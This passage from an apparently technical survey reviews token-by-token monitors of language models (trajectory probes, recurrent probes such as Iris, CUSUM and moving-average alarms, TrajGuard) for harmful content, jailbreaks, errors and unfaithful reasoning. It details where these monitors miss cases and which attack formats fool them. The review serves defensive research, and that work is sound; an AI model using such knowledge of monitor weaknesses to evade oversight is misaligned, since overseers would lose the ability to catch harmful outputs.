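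The choice of pooling may explain part of the remaining difference. With the same template data, static probes for the two Gemma models scored 95.3 and 90.3 on WildGuardMix's test set with average pooling, compared with 86.2 and 81.7 with maximum pooling. The trajectory classifier scored 97.6 and 96.1. The average-pooling probe is also a different type of classifier, so pooling may not account for the whole increase, but the results suggest that maximum pooling worked poorly for these models. A random forest with the mean among its features could correct for that.

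The paper needs a comparison with a random forest trained on the same labels but given only the final score and summaries that ignore order, such as the mean and the quantiles. The catch22 results are the closest substitute. The standard version of catch22 rescales each series, which removes information about its average level. If the researchers used that version, its performance on Aegis is the paper's best evidence that shape matters. However, some implementations skip the rescaling, and the paper doesn't specify which one they used.

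The feature rankings are less encouraging. The researchers ranked the features by SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature moved the classifier's predictions. For harmfulness, the final score and its ratio to the peak score were among the most important features, so the classifier relied heavily on the number that the static probe already gives. Using only two of the six feature groups worked nearly as well, on average, as using all six.

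Refitting the classifier for a new dataset takes much less compute than retraining a probe with 46 to 86 million parameters, and the refitted classifier beat the static probe on Aegis for every model. But refitting still needs labelled reasoning from the monitored model. For Qwen3-32B, a classifier fitted on 1,700 labelled trajectories from WildGuardMix had an AUROC of 71.2 on Aegis, slightly below the static probe's 72.0. With about 86,000 trajectories, it reached 78.6. Classifiers fitted on Aegis also did worse than the static probe on WildGuardMix's test set for five of the seven models. McKenzie and colleagues had improved a static probe with as few as 32 examples from the new setting, and their method would be a natural comparison.

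### Mathematics, and the first 5% of the reasoning

Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained their probe to predict wrong answers using worked solutions with labelled errors. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The static probes were much weaker on this task, with AUROCs of 31 to 76 on GSM8K and 66 to 76 on MATH.

Within MATH, trajectory features helped a little. The classifier, fitted on six of the seven topics and tested on the seventh, beat the static probe in 38 of 49 cases and scored 6.3 points higher on average across all 49. Most of the gain again came from the two Gemma models, which improved by 16.4 and 13.7 points. The other five models gained 2.8 points on average, and none of their 35 individual comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. Some topics had as few as six wrong answers.

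A classifier fitted on one dataset and tested on the other gave no gain over the static probe for any of the five Llama and Qwen models, and did substantially worse on GSM8K. The Gemma models gained 24.3 and 56.6 points on GSM8K, where their static probes were weakest. The lowest static score there was 31, so much of the larger gain may come from correcting a reversed ranking. An earlier draft showed trajectory features ahead because it fitted the classifiers on parts of the test set and reported the best of three for each case.

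Static probes for wrong answers also transfer badly. In *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to Gemma-3-4B's activations just before it began to answer. On datasets the probes were not trained on, the AUROC fell from 0.624 to 0.558 for medical questions and from 0.759 to 0.709 for questions about a passage.

The top ten features for mathematics included the mean-crossing rate and the variance of the acceleration, and none of the ten were among the top ten for harmfulness. Chrabąszcz and colleagues take the mathematics features as a sign that incorrect reasoning is erratic. But they ranked features by average absolute SHAP value, which measures an effect's size but not its direction. Related work on activations reports conflicting directions. *Tracing the Traces* (2025) found that wrong answers tend to involve more total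 movement along a less direct path, whereas *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) found larger changes over time when a reasoning model was right. Both results could hold because the papers measure movement differently, but volatility in itself should not be treated as a warning sign.

The researchers also tested how much of the reasoning the classifier needs. These are average AUROCs over the seven models:

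| Reasoning used | Harmfulness | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| First 5% | 90.6 | 85.7 |
| First 25% | 91.4 | 82.8 |
| All | 94.4 | 84.2 |
| First 50 tokens | 88.8 | 77.7 |
| First 1,000 tokens | 94.3 | 81.6 |
| First 4,000 tokens | 94.4 | 83.1 |

For harmfulness, the classifier improves as it sees more of the reasoning, up to about 1,000 tokens, which is longer than most of the reasoning in those datasets. For mathematics, it does slightly better with the first 5% of the reasoning than with all of it. The median length there was 799 tokens, so 5% is about 40 tokens, or a couple of sentences. With that little text, the classifier isn't using a trend that develops over the course of the reasoning.

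Chrabąszcz and colleagues' classifier may be responding to the difficulty of the question, since it also uses features of the whole prompt. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on activations recorded before the model wrote any tokens. The probes predicted whether the model would answer knowledge questions correctly, including on datasets not used to train them. Long reasoning seems to make this prediction harder. With GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.64 for a linear probe and 0.76 for a small neural network on one measure of success. A classifier restricted to the prompt features would show how much the first 5% of the reasoning adds, but Chrabąszcz and colleagues don't report one.

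Trace length is another possible explanation. A quarter of the mathematics traces had at most 415 tokens and a quarter had at least 2,572, so the first 5% is at most 21 tokens in the shorter group and at least 129 in the longer one. If hard problems lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes, the number of tokens in the first 5% helps predict mistakes. The researchers removed the token count from the features to prevent this. But the remaining features still carry information about length, because the longest run above a threshold is measured in tokens, the number of peaks tends to grow with length, and slopes are changes per token.

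This would explain why the first 5% beats the first 50 tokens by 8 points in the table, even though it is the shorter sample for more than half of the problems. Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude instead that the useful signal is in the long traces. They argue against a length effect because the static probe also gets worse with a fixed number of tokens. But the static probe takes a maximum, which also depends on length. A live monitor can't use the first 5% anyway, because the length of the reasoning isn't known until it ends.

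### When the reasoning looks safe and the answer isn't

The researchers were originally motivated by the fact that a model's reasoning can disagree with its answer. To test this, they pooled 508 examples in which the reasoning looked safe but the answer was harmful, and set each threshold to flag 5% of safe answers. The static probe caught 38.4% of the 508 and the trajectory classifier 42.1%, or about 19 more examples. The classifier did better in six of eight combinations of model and dataset, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.22 for the pooled rates and 0.055 for a test across the eight combinations). The researchers state that this is not evidence of an advantage.

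The paper reports no other detection rates at a fixed false positive rate. Both monitors missed more than half of the cases even at a 5% false positive rate, which is much higher than would be practical for most real monitors.

Not all of the unfaithful cases are deceptive. WildGuard, a language model trained to classify harmful content, labelled the reasoning and the answer separately, and a case counts as unfaithful when the two labels differ. In one example, a user asks for prank call ideas. The model reasons that it should keep them harmless, then suggests pretending to be a stranded hiker who needs help. This looks more like poor judgement than concealment, and the reasoning might contain no sign of it for any probe to detect.

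### The timing of a refusal

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, offer a useful comparison because they add trajectory features step by step. Their method, Temporal Logit Observability, uses the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens instead of its activations. They listed 21 words and phrases that suggest compliance, such as "Sure" and "Step 1", and 26 that suggest refusal, such as "Sorry" and "I can't". The score series is

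S(t) = (mean of the ten highest compliance-token scores) − (mean of the ten highest refusal-token scores)

S(0) is the value at the end of the prompt, before the model writes anything. A positive value means that compliance is ahead. The main timing feature is the first generated token at which refusal takes the lead:

t_cross = the smallest t ≥ 1 with S(t) < 0

They used this to tell successful jailbreaks from failed ones. They tested four models with three kinds of attack on 60 harmful requests, which produced 720 answers. One attack led up to the request over several turns, another added an optimized string of characters, and the third placed the request in a fictional scenario. S started positive but had a negative average over the answer in 40.0% of failed attacks, compared with 7.7% of successful ones.

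| Features | Number | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| S(0) | 1 | 0.680 |
| Average of S over the answer | 1 | 0.758 |
| Average of S over the first five tokens | 1 | 0.771 |
| t_cross | 1 | 0.784 |
| S(0) and averages over the first token, the first three, the first five and the whole answer | 5 | 0.813 |
| Those plus minimum, maximum, standard deviation and range | 9 | 0.806 |
| Those plus t_cross (in tokens and as a share of the answer), number of sign changes and share of positive values | 13 | 0.826 |

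The last three rows are logistic regressions. Using all 13 features instead of only the five averages added 0.013, which is well within the uncertainty, since the 95% intervals are 0.781 to 0.844 for the averages and 0.795 to 0.856 for all 13 features. The features of the trajectory's shape therefore add little once the classifier has the five averages. Those averages already include some information about time, because four of them describe the start of the answer or the moment before it.

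Even the lead of t_cross over a plain average depends on pooling the answers. The attacks' success rate ranged from 5% to 80% across the 12 combinations of model and attack, so a feature can score well on the pooled answers if it merely reflects which combination an answer comes from. When Park and colleagues computed the AUROC within each combination and averaged the 12 results, t_cross fell from 0.784 to 0.679, while the average of S over the whole answer barely changed, at 0.750. Some of the 12 results are very uncertain because three of the combinations had only three or five successful attacks, but they don't support the idea that timing predicts success better than level.

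Park and colleagues also projected each model's activations onto a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts. Over the whole answer, this projection had an average AUROC of 0.826 across the four models, compared with 0.744 for the average of the output score S.

They then tried a rule that replaces an answer with a refusal if t_cross is greater than 5, that is, if refusal has not taken the lead within five tokens. The rule cut the success rate of attacks from 39.6% to 13.1% and stopped no ordinary harmless requests. But when they put harmless requests into the same formats as the attacks, it stopped 46.0% of them. Also requiring a warning sign in S(0) reduced this to 12.6%. The rule therefore detects, in large part, the format of an attack rather than the harm in the request.

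## Sequence models that learn their own temporal features

Every summary so far, from a rolling mean to the 55 trajectory features, uses a formula fixed in advance. A sequence model instead learns from labelled examples what to carry forward from one token to the next. It can also take the activations directly as input, without first reducing them to a probe score. But it needs more labels, and it is harder to tell what it has learned.

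### How a gated recurrent unit works

A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, its state, and updates the list at every token. A common design is the gated recurrent unit, or GRU, which comes from a paper on machine translation, *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014). A simplified version called minGRU, from *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024), is easier to follow. Let x(t) be the input at token t and m(t) the state after reading it. The unit first proposes new content, then computes a gate between 0 and 1, then blends the proposal with the old state:

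m̃(t) = W x(t) + b

g(t) = σ(V x(t) + c)

m(t) = (1 − g(t)) m(t−1) + g(t) m̃(t)

Each entry of the state has its own gate, which depends on the token, and W, V, b and c are learned during training. If the gate were constant, the last line would be the exponential moving average that some probes use for pooling, with α = g.

Suppose one entry records whether the user has asked for something harmful. At the request, the proposed value is 1 and the gate is 0.9, so the entry rises from 0 to 0.9. Over the next 1,000 tokens, which are ordinary code, the proposed value is 0 but the gate is only 0.0001, so the entry falls only to 0.9 × 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.81. If the user then withdraws the request, a token with a proposed value of 0 and a gate of 0.9 lowers the entry to 0.08. An exponential average with α = 0.0001 would decay just as slowly over the code, but the request would have raised it to only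 0.0001.

In the original GRU, the gate and the proposal also depend on the previous state, and a second gate controls how much of that state enters the proposal. (The first gate also sets the share of the old state to keep rather than the share to replace.) Whether the unit stores something can then depend on what it has already stored, but a computer has to process the tokens one at a time. In minGRU, the gate and the proposal depend only on the input, so a computer can calculate them for all tokens at once. Two consecutive updates also combine into a single update of the same form, so the computer can merge neighbouring updates in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. A text of 100,000 tokens takes about 17 rounds of merging instead of 100,000 steps.

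The features in catch22 have fixed definitions, whereas what each entry of a GRU's state measures depends on the training data.

### HALT and the value of order

*HALT* compares recurrent networks with plain summaries. However, it uses output probabilities rather than activations, and it targets hallucination, which need not involve deception. At each token, the detector takes the logarithms of 20 probabilities, those of the chosen token and the 19 most likely alternatives. It also uses the average of these logarithms, the chosen token's rank, and two entropies (measures of how evenly the probability is spread), one including the chosen token and one excluding it. The last input is how much the closeness of the choice changed from the previous token.

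These 25 numbers per token pass through a small network and then five GRU layers, which read the answer in both directions and output a vector of 512 numbers for each token. HALT averages the 15% of these vectors with the largest norm, and a linear classifier turns the average into a probability. The detector has about five million parameters. The researchers trained it on about 60,000 labelled responses from four kinds of task and tested it on ten kinds. Other models had written many of the responses, so the researchers ran them through Llama-3.1-8B to get the probabilities.

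The results use F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that really are hallucinations) with recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for hallucinated answers and one for correct answers. On one of the ten tasks, 80% of the test answers are hallucinations. A detector that flags every answer has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 1 for hallucinations, so its F1 is 0.89. It never identifies a correct answer, so its F1 for correct answers is 0 and its macro-F1 is 0.445. Five of the methods compared with HALT scored exactly that.

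| Model | Input | Overall macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | Summary statistics of the answer | 0.418 |
| Logistic regression | Summary statistics of the answer | 0.430 |
| Recurrent network without gates, both directions | Every token | 0.551 |
| Convolutional network | Every token | 0.565 |
| GRU, forwards only | Every token | 0.600 |
| Transformer | Every token | 0.618 |
| GRU, both directions | Every token | 0.670 |

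The 24-point gap between logistic regression and the full GRU may not be strong evidence for temporal structure, because the baseline is suspiciously weak. *HALT* elsewhere gives the score of weighted random guessing as 0.507, so both summary models did worse than chance. Unlike AUROC, F1 depends on the threshold, and *HALT* uses one threshold for all ten tasks. The summary models may have ranked answers reasonably well within each task but scored poorly because the threshold suited only some tasks.

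In this comparison, the sequence models also get richer input, a nonlinear network that combines the numbers at each token, and a pooling step that singles out a few tokens, none of which requires token order. Richer input explains only part of the gap, because the GRU still reached 0.593 with one probability per token instead of 20. The GRU gained 7 points from reading in both directions, which suggests that context matters, though the second direction may also add parameters. Isolating the value of order would require removing only the recurrence, or shuffling the tokens of every answer before training, and the paper reports neither test.

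Answer length alone predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.72 for HALT, so length is not HALT's main signal. The detector is specific to the model whose probabilities it reads. The Llama version's macro-F1 fell from 0.670 to 0.540, not far above random guessing, when it was applied to probabilities from Qwen 2.5-7B.

### The Iris Cyber Probe

Reflection AI built the Iris Cyber Probe to detect cyber misuse of its model Beam. Alfano and colleagues take the 5,120 numbers that enter one layer, reduce them to 64 with a small network, and feed those to a minGRU with 128 state entries. A linear layer turns the state into a score at every token. Nearly all of the probe's roughly 350,000 parameters are in the step from 5,120 numbers to 64, and the recurrent matrices W and V contain only 2 × 64 × 128 = 16,384. The tests also include a stateless probe that reads the same kind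 of activations.

The labels are unusually detailed. A language model divided each recorded session into chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation. It answered a fixed set of policy questions about each chunk, using the conversation up to that point, and left the chunk unlabelled if the answers didn't determine a label. This gave about a million labelled training chunks from 52,387 sessions. A chunk can contain both a harmful command and the reasoning that leads to it, so an alarm during the reasoning counts as correct.

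The researchers trained six architectures on these labels. The ranking scores in the table are areas under the curve for false positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that chance is 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. For the last two columns, they set each probe's thresholds to flag at most 5% of benign validation sessions.

| Probe | Ranking of chunks | Ranking of sessions | Harmful chunks caught | Benign chunks flagged |
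|---|---|---|---|---|
| minGRU (Iris) | 0.884 | 0.950 | 93.1% | 10.8% |
| Mamba-2, another recurrent design | 0.878 | 0.947 | 93.3% | 12.1% |
| Attention to the last 2,048 tokens, minGRU for older ones | 0.875 | 0.949 | 94.2% | 13.2% |
| Attention to all earlier tokens | 0.871 | 0.951 | 95.5% | 16.0% |
| Stateless neural network | 0.835 | 0.939 | 83.3% | 8.7% |
| Attention-weighted average of all tokens so far | 0.786 | 0.930 | 88.4% | 16.7% |

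Three other probes caught more harmful chunks than Iris but also flagged more benign ones. The 5% limit applies to whole sessions, and Iris flagged 5.4% of the benign test sessions. Most of its false alarms on chunks came from sessions that contained harm, where it flagged 21.0% of the benign chunks, compared with 0.8% in wholly benign sessions. Some of the false alarms in sessions with harm may be labelling errors, because the researchers looked at such chunks and thought many were harmful.

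The effect of recurrence is clearer at the stricter 1% setting, where Iris caught 65.0% of harmful chunks and the stateless network caught 50.3%. The difference was much smaller for whole sessions, at 80.2% versus 75.7%.

### Why memory helps to locate harm

A session counts as caught if any chunk in it crosses the threshold. The harmful test sessions contained about nine harmful chunks each, so a stateless probe can miss most of those chunks and still catch the session if one is obviously harmful on its own. But locating the harm within a session requires a correct decision about every chunk. A command that overwrites a database is routine in some sessions and sabotage in others, and the words that show which it is may be thousands of tokens earlier. Attention may have copied that information into the current activation, but a stateful probe can also store it in its own state.

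Alfano and colleagues plot one real session, chosen to illustrate the difference, in which neither probe flagged any of the eight benign chunks. Iris flagged all eight harmful chunks, while the stateless network missed four of the later ones, in which the model was giving assistance. A test on isolated requests, which have no earlier conversation to remember, provides more systematic support. At the 1% setting, Iris flagged 67.6% of the harmful requests and the stateless network flagged 66.7%.

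The probe also has to let the influence of earlier tokens fade, so that its score falls while a model refuses a harmful request. An attention-weighted average over the whole session can't easily discount earlier tokens, because a token with a large weight stays in the average. That may be why this average ranked chunks worst, even though it has access to all the earlier tokens.

The training labels mattered more than the architecture. In one matched pair of experiments, the researchers trained the same minGRU once with chunk labels and once with a single label per session. With session labels, its ranking score for chunks of model assistance fell from 0.860 to 0.624, while its score for sessions rose from 0.943 to 0.960. A session label doesn't penalize a state that rises once in response to harm and then stays high to the end. Replacing the minGRU with the stateless network in the table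 lowered the chunk score by only 0.05.

The comparison lacks a baseline with longer smoothing. The researchers tried smoothing each probe's scores over only one or four tokens, and the best stateless network used no smoothing. Cunningham and colleagues had found that windows of about 16 tokens worked best for their linear probe, so ordinary smoothing over a longer window might have closed part of the gap.

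### Why recurrence needed more data

With 10,000 labelled chunks, the minGRU and the stateless network ranked chunks about equally well. The minGRU did better than the stateless network as the training set grew, and it was still improving at a million chunks. The minGRU probably needs more data because it learns what to remember from pairs of similar passages whose labels differ due to something earlier in the session, while the stateless network can learn from any token that looks harmful by itself. Sessions in this dataset contain about 20 labelled chunks each, so 10,000 chunks come from only about 500 sessions, which gives the minGRU few different histories to learn from.

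The source of the training data also matters. When the researchers trained Iris only on sessions from their automated attacker, its ranking score for chunks from real users and outside vendors was 0.698. Training on a mixed set of about the same size raised the score to 0.836. The same change raised the stateless network's score from 0.647 to 0.774. Recurrence therefore helped with both training sets, but less than half as much as the mixed data did.

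### What it costs to run

Iris needs about 690,000 arithmetic operations per token, regardless of session length. The probe that attends to all earlier tokens needs more as the session grows, averaging about 10.7 million per token for a session of 19,200 tokens, close to the median length. The stateless network needs 1.3 million because its best version reduces the activation to 128 numbers instead of 64.

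The delay comes mostly from coordination. In the serving test, users received each token only after the probe had scored it. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe on one of Beam's four GPUs, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Adding a fifth GPU for the probe cut the loss to 0.6%.

### Differential equations and tensor summaries

*HD-NDEs* (2025) starts from a weakness of probes that read only the last token. "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" end in the same words, and their final activations can be nearly identical. The method instead treats the activations as points on a continuous path and trains a neural network to describe how a state moves along it. In the version called a neural controlled differential equation, the simplest way of solving the equation gives

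m(t+1) = m(t) + F(t, m(t)) · [y(t+1) − y(t)]

where y(t) is the activation reduced to 1,024 principal components and F is a neural network. This is a recurrent network whose input is the change from one token to the next.

The researchers created false statements by changing a few words in true ones. On this data, their methods improved AUROC by more than 14% on average over probes that read one token. With Llama-2-7B and statements about companies, the best single-token probe scored 56.4 out of 100, and the best differential equation model scored 73.8. On ordinary question answering, where the researchers picked pairs of answers with very different wording, the methods scored within six points of each other.

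The comparison shows that one token can be too few, but it doesn't show that differential equations are needed to solve this, because the baselines include no GRU and no probe pooled over all tokens. A detector that sees every token might also just learn that words such as "doesn't" mark the edited statements. Another version of the method, with added random noise, performed best for Llama-2-7B on three of the four sets of statements. In its equation, the text affects only the starting state, so its success is hard to attribute to tracking activations from token to token.

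A method that discards order altogether did well on short answers. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, take nine middle layers and record, for every dimension, the maximum over the tokens and the 5th and 95th percentiles. They also take the same percentiles of the change from each layer to the next. Each summary is a matrix X with a row for each layer and a column for each dimension or percentile. A Tucker decomposition compresses it from both sides:

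G = Uᵀ X V

Here U combines the layers into four or five patterns and V combines the columns into 64. Fitting U and V needs no labels. A random forest then takes the three compressed summaries as input, which together contain 896 numbers.

This detector had a higher AUROC than ACT-ViT, a transformer that reads a grid of layers and token positions, in six of eight combinations of model and dataset. ACT-ViT scored higher on TriviaQA with both models. TriviaQA has 9,960 questions, far more than the other datasets, which fits the pattern that learned sequence models need more data.

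Sharma and colleagues also tested directly whether token order matters. They divided each answer into two, four or eight consecutive parts and summarized each part separately, so that the classifier could tell early tokens from late ones. This raised the AUROC by at most 0.37 points, and using eight parts lowered it by as much as 1.5. This is a cleaner test than the one in *HALT* because the summaries stay the same. But the answers had at most 64 tokens, so the test can't show whether order matters in a session of 19,000 tokens.

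Their paper also shows how the choice of train-test split can inflate a flexible detector's score. Each question had ten sampled answers. When the researchers split the data by answer, about 94% of the questions appeared in both the training and test sets, and their detector's AUROC on one dataset rose from 79.3 to 91.1. Splitting by question, so that all ten answers stay in the same set, removes this advantage.

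### Learned or fixed features

None of these papers compares a recurrent network with a set such as catch22 on the same series. The nearest comparison comes from Chrabąszcz and colleagues, whose convolutional network trained on probe trajectories did no better than their hand-built features. So the choice depends mostly on practical matters, starting with how many labels are available. Sharma and colleagues reached AUROCs of 77 and 82 with their two models using only 5% of the training questions from TruthfulQA, at most 31 questions with ten answers each. A recurrent probe that needs more than 10,000 labelled chunks to beat a stateless one suits cyber misuse, where an automated attacker can generate sessions. It suits deception less well, since AgentDecept had only 37 deceptive runs in its test set. A compromise is to run a recurrent network over a few fixed measurements, as the detector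 EigenTrack does with covariance spectra.

Fixed features are easier to explain, because "the longest run above 0.7" means the same thing in every model, while an entry of a learned state has no name. A single minGRU is less opaque than most networks, though. If the state starts at zero, unrolling the update gives

m(t) = Σ k(s, t) g(s) m̃(s), summed over s from 1 to t

where k(s, t) is the product of (1 − g(r)) for r from s + 1 to t, the share that survives from token s to token t. Iris computes its logit as a weighted sum of the state's entries, so one could calculate exactly how much each earlier token contributed to an alarm. This would identify the position but not necessarily the words responsible, because the activation at token s already contains information that attention copied from earlier text.

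HALT's best version is unsuitable for live monitoring because it has to read the answer in both directions. Many of catch22's features also need a finished series, so a monitor would have to recompute them over a sliding window. A running mean, variance or lag-1 autocorrelation can instead be updated at each token, with even less arithmetic than a minGRU.

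## Raising an alarm on a jailbreak during generation

A score that updates at every token lets a monitor stop a harmful answer partway through. *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) points out that a check on the finished answer comes too late to keep harmful content from the user. But deciding early is harder, because the text so far doesn't show whether a paragraph about a poison will lead to a recipe or a safety warning. According to *FreoStream* (2026), this lack of future text causes two common failures: monitors block sensitive but harmless answers, and they miss jailbreaks. The monitor also makes a decision at every token, and each decision is another chance of a false alarm. Waiting for more evidence helps with both problems, but the user receives more of the harmful answer in the meantime.

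### How false alarms add up

Suppose every token in a harmless session has a probability p of causing a false alarm. If the tokens are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n tokens is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If errors are independent across tokens, a monitor that correctly classifies 99.99% of harmless tokens would raise a false alarm in 63% of harmless 10,000-token sessions (1 − 0.9999^10,000 = 0.63). To flag only 1% of those sessions, it could raise at most about one false alarm per million tokens.

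Real scores are correlated across tokens, so false alarms tend to come in clusters. Suppose the per-token rate is still 0.0001 but false alarms come in runs of ten. A harmless 10,000-token session still contains one falsely flagged token on average, but these tokens are concentrated in fewer sessions, so the monitor flags about 10% of harmless sessions instead of the 63% it would flag if scores were independent. If all the scores in a session rose and fell together, it would flag only 0.01%.

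*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that, without any assumption about dependence, the false positive rate for a session of n tokens can lie anywhere between the per-token rate p and np, here 0.01% and 100%. The per-token rate is therefore almost useless for predicting how many sessions a monitor will flag. The effective sample size from earlier doesn't solve this, because it describes how averages vary, not how extreme scores cluster.

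It is simpler to measure the false alarm rate directly. This involves running the monitor on many harmless sessions, recording the highest score in each, and setting the threshold so that only the allowed share of these maxima exceeds it. The maxima already reflect the correlation between tokens, but they also depend on session length, so the harmless sessions have to be as long as those in actual use.

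### Two classical change detectors

Quality engineers worked on a similar problem in the 1950s. When a machine slips slightly out of adjustment, no single measurement looks wrong, but the measurements stay a little too high. Two detectors from that period combine weak evidence from many measurements.

One is the exponentially weighted moving average E(t), which some probes also use for pooling. As a change detector, it starts at the scores' normal mean μ instead of 0. JMP's *Statistical Details for the EWMA Control Chart Platform*, documentation for a statistics program, calls this starting point the target value. If α is again the weight of the newest score and σ is the standard deviation of the scores, the rule is

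alarm when E(t) > μ + Lσ √(α/(2 − α))

The term σ√(α/(2 − α)) is the long-run standard deviation of E when the scores are independent, and L is the number of these standard deviations to tolerate.

The other is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954. It adds up how far each score x(t) exceeds a reference value k:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k), with S(0) = 0

alarm when S(t) ≥ h

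Without the floor at zero, a long harmless stretch would push the sum far below zero, and a later attack would take a long time to bring it back up. Ideally, the amount added at each token is log[p₁(x)/p₀(x)], where x is the score and p₁ and p₀ are its probability densities after and before the change. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 and a shift in the mean from 0 to 1, this equals x − 0.5, so k = 0.5.

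Consider an invented series of 16 scores whose mean rises from 0 to 1 at token 9:

- Tokens 1 to 8: 0.5, −1, 2, −0.5, −1, 0.5, 0, −0.5
- Tokens 9 to 16: 1, 1.5, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5

The highest score after the shift is 1.5, so any threshold on single scores low enough to detect the shift would also raise a false alarm at token 3. The table shows both detectors. The moving average uses α = 0.2 and L = 2, which gives a threshold of 0.67, and the CUSUM uses k = 0.5 and h = 3.

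| Token | Score | Moving average | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| 8 | −0.5 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 1.5 |
| 11 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.54 | 2 |
| 13 | 1.5 | 0.73 (alarm) | 3 (alarm) |

The spike at token 3 triggers neither detector. Both raise an alarm at token 13, four tokens after the shift began. The moving average then levels off near the new mean of 1, so it might never raise an alarm if its threshold were well above 1, but the CUSUM keeps growing for as long as the shift lasts.

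These thresholds are far too low for real use. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, a CUSUM with h = 3 would raise a false alarm about every 120 tokens, by a standard approximation. Raising h to 12 would increase the interval to about a million tokens, so about 1% of 10,000-token sessions would have a false alarm. The average delay would grow only from about 6 tokens to 24, because delay increases with the logarithm of the time between false alarms.

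Correlated scores worsen this tradeoff because a random rise lasts for many tokens, and the CUSUM adds it up as if each token were independent evidence. Standard tables of the time between false alarms, such as the one in SAS's *EWMACHART Statement*, are calculated for independent data, so a threshold taken from them would produce too many false alarms on a language model. The session maxima described above are a safer basis for h as well.

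### What accumulation adds on real text

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) tested a CUSUM within single answers to detect hallucinations rather than jailbreaks. The detectors used 33 features per token, computed from the text and the output probabilities instead of activations. Of the 2,700 test answers, 943 contained a hallucination with a marked starting point. Itkin set every threshold to allow one false alarm per 100 tokens of correct text.

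A linear score for each token detected hallucinations after 30.8 tokens on average. Replacing it with boosted decision trees, which also score each token separately, cut the delay to 17.9 tokens. Running a CUSUM on the trees' scores cut it to 13.4. A gated recurrent unit with a CUSUM took 11.5 tokens, but the difference from 13.4 was within the noise. Improving the score for each token therefore cut the delay by almost three times as much as accumulating evidence across tokens.

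These averages cover only the hallucinations that a detector caught, between 24% and 40% of the total. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay to the end of the answer, the average rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. Even this performance requires an unrealistic number of false alarms, because each of the roughly 120 tokens in an answer can trigger one. Itkin calculates that flagging only 1% of correct answers would require a false alarm rate of about 0.0001 per token.

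*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin et al., 2026) applies a CUSUM to jailbreaks that build up over several turns. It projects the activations of Qwen2.5-7B onto five directions related to refusal, and a small network turns the result into one risk score per turn. The CUSUM adds the logit of this score minus its average in harmless conversations. In uncertain cases, the system also simulates how the conversation might continue.

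The CUSUM lowered the false positive rate on harmless conversations from 13.8% to 7.9%. It also lowered the share of attacks caught from 93.8% to 88.7% and shortened the average warning before the model complied from 1.49 turns to 1.11. A stricter threshold on the single-turn scores might have had the same effect, but the comparison doesn't include one.

The reference value also limits the method to short conversations. Yan and colleagues subtract the harmless average rather than a value halfway between harmless and harmful, so in a harmless conversation the sum has no tendency to return to zero. Random variation makes it drift upwards as the conversation grows. This drift has little effect over the five or so turns in their main dataset, but it would matter over hundreds of turns.

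### How TrajGuard works

*TrajGuard* monitors activations token by token and has a language model make a second check when they look suspicious. To define two reference regions, it records a model's activations on 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions, reduces them to 64 principal components, and computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of each group. It uses only instructions because models refuse many malicious requests, which leaves too few harmful answers to learn from.

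The distance from an activation to a region is the Mahalanobis distance:

D(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

where z is the activation after the reduction to 64 numbers. In one dimension this is just |z − μ|/σ, the number of standard deviations from the mean. In two dimensions, suppose a group has a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 10 in the other, uncorrelated with the first. A point five units from the mean is at a distance of 5 in the first direction but only 0.5 in the second.

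TrajGuard turns these distances into an alarm as follows:

1. In each of eight layers, it averages the activations of the last three tokens and computes r = D_benign − D_malicious. A positive r means that the activation is closer to the malicious region.
2. It takes a truncated mean of r over the last eight tokens, which leaves out the most extreme values.
3. It averages the results over the eight layers to get r̄(t).
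4. It updates a moving average, p(t) = 0.2 r̄(t) + 0.8 p(t−1), which starts at 0.
5. If p(t) reaches a threshold for three tokens in a row, generation pauses.
6. A language model reads the user's request and the partial answer and labels the answer safe or unsafe. If it is unsafe, generation stops. If it is safe, p returns to 0 and the answer continues.

In the main experiments, the model under attack also acts as the judge. The paper calls the method training-free because it trains no network, but the method uses labelled instructions for the two regions and a separate set of jailbreaks to choose the layers.

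The paper's main text gives the distance without the square root, while its appendix includes it. The two versions can rank tokens differently. The value r equals twice the log-likelihood ratio of two normal distributions plus a constant only if the root is omitted, which makes the version without the root close to the ideal input for a CUSUM.

TrajGuard relies mainly on recent tokens. Ignoring the truncation, its three smoothing steps delay a change by an average of 1, 3.5 and 4 tokens, and the rule of three in a row adds two more. The total delay of 10.5 tokens is similar to the windows of 10 to 16 tokens that worked best for the Gemini and Claude probes.

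### The drift while the model answers

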